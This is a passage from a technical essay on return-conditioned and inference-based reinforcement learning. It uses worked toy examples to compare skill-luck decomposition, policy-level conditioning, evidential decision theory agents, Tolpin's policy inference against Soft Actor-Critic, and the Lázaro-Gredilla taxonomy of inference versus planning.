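Skill is the sum of the advantages of the agent's actions. Luck is the sum, over all chance events, of the value of the state that followed minus the average value of the states that could have followed. All the values are calculated as if the prior policy makes the later choices.

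The photographer's chance of a picture changed during a successful day on the pass, and the formula assigns each change to her or to the road:

| Event | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| the day begins | 0.20 | average |
| she chooses the risky plan | −0.05 | skill |
| the road is clear | +0.35 | luck |
| she takes the upper track | +0.50 | skill |
| total | 1.00 | |

Luck averages zero, so only skill can make one policy's average return higher than another's, as in the performance difference lemma.

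In the three-action game, the gamble returns −2.5 on average, so a return of 1 from it includes 3.5 points of luck, while a return of 1 from the safe action includes none. Return conditioning gives both episodes the same label. Subtracting the luck lowers the gamble's label to −2.5 and leaves the safe action's at 1, the same labels that ESPER's clusters give.

With several decisions, subtracting luck from the return is not enough. Without the luck, the photographer's successful day would score 0.65, and a day when rockfall blocked the road would score 0.15. Conditioning on the higher score still implies a clear road, since she can show skill at the fork only if she gets there. The score therefore fails the test in Paster and colleagues' theorem. Pan and Schölkopf use the split between skill and luck to work out how much each action contributed to a result, and do not propose it as a target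 for return conditioning.

### The wrong target or the wrong method?

Papers from 2022 blamed these failures on randomness in the environment. Russo, writing in 2026, blames a success event that differs from the real objective. The single-decision examples make it possible to check how far the two explanations agree:

| Example | Recorded player's average | Target | Model's average | Best average |
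|---|---|---|---|---|
| certain 10 or a chance of 100 | 5.5 | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| three actions | below −0.5 | 1 | −0.17 | 1 |
| two arms, one rarely used | 0.18 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

(In the three-action game the recorded player's average must be below −0.5 because the second gamble also loses on average.)

Russo's explanation fully fits the example with a chance of 100. The developer wants a high average but asks for a rare event, and the model ends up worse than the player it learned from. This requires randomness, because a deterministic action that had once returned 100 would always return 100. Both explanations are therefore right about this case.

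With the two arms, the only possible returns are 0 and 1, so asking for 1 is the same as using faithful labels, and the target matches the objective perfectly. The model still falls far short of the best arm. Russo's other explanation for disappointing results is a small action-influence, but here it is large, at 1.78, and the model's average return is nearly three times the recorded player's. The model falls short because the player used the good arm so rarely that even a large relative gain leaves the model far from the best policy. The target is just as faithful in 2048, where the player scores 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, so a mismatch between target and objective cannot explain that result either.

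The papers also use different standards for return conditioning. Russo's theorem guarantees only that conditioning on the right event will not make the agent worse than the recorded player, and none of the examples contradicts this. Paster and colleagues and Yang and colleagues want a model that delivers, on average, the return it was asked for. Brandfonbrener and colleagues want one that performs nearly as well as the best policy. In the last two rows of the table, the model meets Russo's standard but fails the other two.

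If the target is faithful, a developer who can collect new episodes will close the remaining gap by running more rounds. In the two-armed example, each round multiplies the odds of the good arm by 9, so a second round raises the average return to 0.82 and a third to 0.89. If the target is badly chosen, more rounds make the agent choose the gamble more often.

A developer who has only the old record cannot do this and has to get more out of that record in a single step. ESPER and dichotomy of control do so by estimating average returns, which brings back much of the value estimation that return conditioning was meant to avoid.

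## Conditioning on whole policies instead of single actions

The photographer ranked the hut above the mountain pass because she judged the morning's choice by itself and left the choice at the fork to a coin flip. She can avoid this mistake by making both choices at once, before she knows anything about the road. Her options are then complete policies, and each day consists of one decision followed by chance events.

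### Four policies for one day

A deterministic policy names one action for every state. With two plans for the morning and two tracks at the fork, there are four such policies. Suppose that she writes each one on a card, draws a card at random at breakfast and follows it all day. Bayes' rule gives

P(policy | success) = P(policy) × P(success | policy) / P(success)

The card has no connection with the rockfall, so P(success | policy) is the policy's true success rate, with clear and blocked roads in their real proportions:

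| Policy | Prior | True success rate | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| hut (upper track at the fork) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| hut (lower track at the fork) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| pass, upper track | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| pass, lower track | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The most probable policy is now the best one. This is always true with equal priors, because each policy's posterior is proportional to its true success rate, and the card fixes every later choice, so none can be misjudged.

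Taken alone, the morning's action is still more likely to be the hut, by 0.625 to 0.375. The figures are unchanged because adding up the policies that begin at the pass averages the good track with the useless one. The two hut policies differ only at a fork that neither reaches, so the hut is counted twice. If the fork had a third track, also without ibex, there would be three hut policies and the hut's share would rise to 0.714, although "pass, upper track" would remain the most probable single policy. To benefit from conditioning on policies, she therefore has to pick a whole policy and take its first action.

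She also has to give each policy the same prior. If she replaced the two hut cards with one card and made it twice as likely as each of the others, that card would become the most probable, with a posterior of 0.625, although it is not the best.

Drawing a new card in proportion to the posterior, instead of taking the most probable one, gives her a success rate of 0.269, exactly what she got by conditioning at each step. In other problems the two differ. Once the commuter has boarded her train, she has four policies, since she can walk or take the tram after a punctual arrival and after a late one:

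| After a punctual train | After a late train | Success rate | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | tram | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| walk | walk | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| tram | tram | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| tram | walk | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The best policy is again the most probable. But if she draws a policy from this posterior, she will walk 45 per cent of the time when the train is late, although walking then always fails. A policy with that flaw still does well on punctual days, which are twice as common, so conditioning on success lowers its probability only slightly. Drawing a policy this way, she succeeds 55 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent if she conditions again at the station and 70 per cent if she follows the most probable policy.

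### Settling the policy before chance acts

The photographer's calculation works because she draws the card before she reaches the road. Suppose she goes back to tossing coins and tries to estimate the value of "pass, upper track" from her 200 risky days. She keeps every day on which she did nothing that contradicted the policy. That includes the 30 days on which she took the upper track and all 140 blocked days, because she never reached the fork on those days. She drops the 30 days on which she took the lower track. The road was clear on 30 of the 170 days she kept, so the policy seems to succeed 18 per cent of the time, and she would stay in the hut. Had she used cards, half of the blocked days would have belonged to the lower-track card, leaving the upper-track card with 30 successes in 100 days, or 30 per cent.

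Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, define agents that make these two kinds of prediction. Both agents follow evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own action as evidence about the world. The *action-evidential* agent predicts what it will observe next from

P(next observation | history, action)

The *policy-evidential* agent adds the event that its later actions will agree with its policy:

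P(next observation | history, action, later actions agree with the policy)

The two agents make the same predictions when there is only one decision. When there are several, both assume that they will carry out their own policy, but only the policy-evidential agent treats this as evidence about what will happen in the meantime. If the photographer models herself as the coin tosser in her record, the action-evidential value of the pass is 0.30, which is correct, while the policy-evidential value is 0.18.

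Everitt and colleagues consider a similar worry, that a policy-evidential agent could make rain seem less likely by planning to do something improbable whenever it rains. They answer that most such plans fail, because once it was raining the agent would have a better action and would not keep to the plan. This answer doesn't help the photographer, because taking the upper track is the best thing to do at the fork. It lowers her estimate of a clear road only because a coin tosser takes it half the time, whereas everybody turns back at a rockfall.

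In their own example, the hidden fact is whether an agent has a parasite that makes people fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. Both evidential agents would refuse to pet the kitten, because petting it is a sign of infection. The policy-evidential agent treats this refusal as evidence that it is probably healthy even before a kitten appears, so it skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent has learned nothing yet about whether it is infected, so it goes to the doctor.

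The difference disappears if the agent treats its actions as interventions, written do(a) in the shopkeeper's case. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the next action gives the same prediction as intervening on the whole remaining policy, because actions set by intervention are not evidence about anything that came before them. A card drawn at random before the day begins also removes the difference.

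### Weighting policies by their average return

Listing every policy is possible only in very small problems. On a grid of 16 squares with four possible moves in each, there are 4¹⁶ deterministic policies, or more than four billion. Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, approximates the posterior by simulation instead. All deterministic policies start with equal priors, and each has the weight

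exp(expected return)

Exact conditioning on optimality variables averages the exponentials of the possible returns, which is why it favoured the driver's gamble. Tolpin's weight is the exponential of the average return. For the driver, this makes paying exp(4) times as probable as not paying, the same odds as under fixed dynamics.

The weight always ranks policies by expected return, but how sharply it separates them depends on the scale of the rewards. If the photographer scores a picture at different numbers of points, her posterior becomes:

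| Points for a picture | Each hut policy | Pass, upper track | Pass, lower track | Pass in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.261 | 0.274 | 0.203 | 0.478 |
| 10 | 0.268 | 0.442 | 0.022 | 0.464 |
| 20 | 0.212 | 0.575 | 0.001 | 0.577 |

The best policy is the most probable in every row, but the pass is the most probable morning action only when a picture is worth about 14 points or more. Tolpin interprets the scale of the rewards as a measure of how certain the agent is about its preferences. In this view, an agent with small rewards has reason to vary its behaviour. This interpretation is optional, and someone who only wants the highest average return would take the most probable policy.

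Tolpin's program runs ten candidate policies through an episode side by side. It gives more weight to those that collect more reward, copies them in place of weaker ones, and trains a neural network to propose better actions. A candidate chooses an action on its first visit to a state and repeats it on every later visit, so that it follows a single deterministic policy. When two candidates take the same action in the same state for the same number of times, the simulator sends both to the same next state. Without this rule, a candidate that found the road clear by chance would get more weight than an equally good one that found it blocked.

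The paper proves that the training steps follow, on average, the slope of a well-defined objective, but not that maximizing this objective gives every policy exactly its intended weight. The program compares candidates by the exponentials of returns from single episodes, so some optimism could remain even with shared luck.

A test on a small slippery grid shows how much it matters that candidates share the same luck. Reaching the goal earns 5 points, entering a swamp loses 5, and half of all moves slide in a neighbouring direction. With shared luck, the agent mostly stepped away from the swamp before approaching the goal. When each candidate had its own luck, the agent often took the shortest path, with a one-in-four chance of slipping into the swamp. It reached the goal less often and had a lower average return. Tolpin identifies this as the optimism of Levine's exact posterior, in which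 the agent infers the dynamics along with the policy.

Using several candidates mattered too. With only one, the program consistently settled on a worse solution in a grid that had several good routes.

Tolpin also compared the method with Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm that maximizes return plus an entropy term. The table gives average returns over 25 training runs, with both methods at a temperature of 1:

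| Problem | Policy inference | Soft Actor-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | −0.19 | −0.32 |
| Triangle Tireworld, easiest version | 1.07 | 1.33 |
| Triangle Tireworld, hardest version | −4.89 | −5.07 |
| Academic Advising, version 1 | −65.2 | −48.6 |
| Academic Advising, version 2 | −113.6 | −106.7 |
| Academic Advising, version 3 | −87.8 | −84.4 |

Policy inference did better than Soft Actor-Critic in blackjack, but with a temperature of 0.01 and five times as much training, Soft Actor-Critic averaged −0.08, close to the best possible average of −0.05. In Triangle Tireworld, a driver has to reach a destination and gets stuck if a tyre goes flat when there is no spare in the car. Soft Actor-Critic had the higher average in seven of the ten versions, often by a small margin. In Academic Advising, a student chooses courses that they may fail, and Soft Actor-Critic had the higher average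 in all three versions that either method could reliably solve. These results support the claim that one can infer policies without becoming optimistic about chance, but they give no general reason to expect higher returns from policy inference.

The agents in these tests drew their actions from the posterior, which partly explains the blackjack result. A hand wins or loses at most one point, so good and mediocre policies have similar weights, as in the first row of the photographer's table.

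The search requires a lot of simulation. With ten candidates and 50,000 rounds, it runs half a million episodes, or up to ten million moves in a grid world with 20-step episodes, while Soft Actor-Critic trained on one million moves. In the harder versions of Academic Advising, both methods either gave very different results from run to run or settled on nearly random behaviour that kept costs down without completing the degree.

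Fixing each policy in advance also means that one small mistake can ruin an episode. If a candidate walks into a wall on its first visit to a square, it stays on that square and repeats the move until the episode ends. Tolpin suggests letting candidates occasionally choose a new action when they return to a state.

### Summing over chance and choosing the best action

An ordinary planner finds the best policy without comparing complete policies one by one. It works backwards, averaging over what chance might do next and taking the best action in each state. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show that the common types of inference differ from planning in where they add up possibilities and where they pick the best:

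- The most probable trajectory picks the best combination of actions and chance events.
- The most probable action sequence is the one with the highest chance of success once all chance events are added up, but the agent must fix it in advance.
- Marginal inference adds up both chance events and actions, and so averages over poor later choices.
- Planning adds up chance events but picks the best action after seeing each result.

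In the paper, all four maximize an energy term plus an entropy term, and only the entropy term differs. The energy term rewards high returns and agreement with the true dynamics. For planning, the entropy term includes the randomness of each next state, given the current state and action, but not the randomness of the actions. For marginal inference it includes both, and for the most probable trajectory it includes neither.

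Three versions of the photographer's problem show what can go wrong. The first is the original. In the second, the ibex are on the upper track on half of the days and on the lower track on the others, and she can see them from the fork. In the third, they are always on the upper track but the road is clear on only one day in five, and her log distinguishes morning from afternoon visits to the hut, which are equally common. Each cell gives the estimated chance of success for the hut and then for the pass:

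| Version | Most probable trajectory | Most probable action sequence | Marginal inference | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.25, **0.30** | 0.25, **0.30** | **0.25**, 0.15 | 0.25, **0.30** |
| ibex on either track | **0.25**, 0.15 | **0.25**, 0.15 | **0.25**, 0.15 | 0.25, **0.30** |
| road rarely clear | 0.125, **0.20** | **0.25**, 0.20 | **0.25**, 0.10 | **0.25**, 0.20 |

When the ibex change tracks, only planning accounts for her being able to look before she turns. A fixed sequence must specify the track in the morning, so it is wrong half the time. In the last version, picking the most probable trajectory wrongly leads her to the pass, because the hut's successes are split by time of day into two kinds and this method counts only one. It would give the right choice if she stopped recording the time of day.

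Most of these differences disappear when there is little randomness, because an agent that knows which state it will be in can include the right action for that state in a fixed sequence. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that, in general, the value of the most probable trajectory is at most that of the best sequence, which is at most that of planning. The value from marginal inference with equal action priors also never exceeds that of the best sequence. For a success-or-failure goal, these methods therefore tend to underestimate what an agent can achieve, even when their forecasts of individual chance events are optimistic.

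Finding the best fixed sequence can also be harder than finding the best policy. A planner can choose the action for each state separately, while a fixed sequence has to suit every state that might arise. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues note that the sequence problem is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known, even where planning has a fast exact solution.

This explains why the fixed-sequence method missed two thirds of the reward in their test of reactions. It recalculated its plan at every step, so it could have reacted when the time came, but its plans did not account for later recalculation, much as the photographer did not anticipate choosing well at the fork. An agent that followed the most probable trajectory would have averaged only about 0.13.

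Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues list earlier planning methods by type, covering all the standard types. Attias looked for the most probable trajectory. A program that searches for action sequences came second in the 2018 planning competition.

Their own tests used older competition problems, from 2011. On a scale of randomness from 0 (deterministic dynamics) to 1 (every next state equally likely), even the two sets of problems on which planning did clearly better scored only 0.18 and 0.23. The generated problems in which planning beat every alternative were more random, but they had only four time steps and two possible actions. The evidence that planning does better in large, highly random problems is therefore mainly theoretical.
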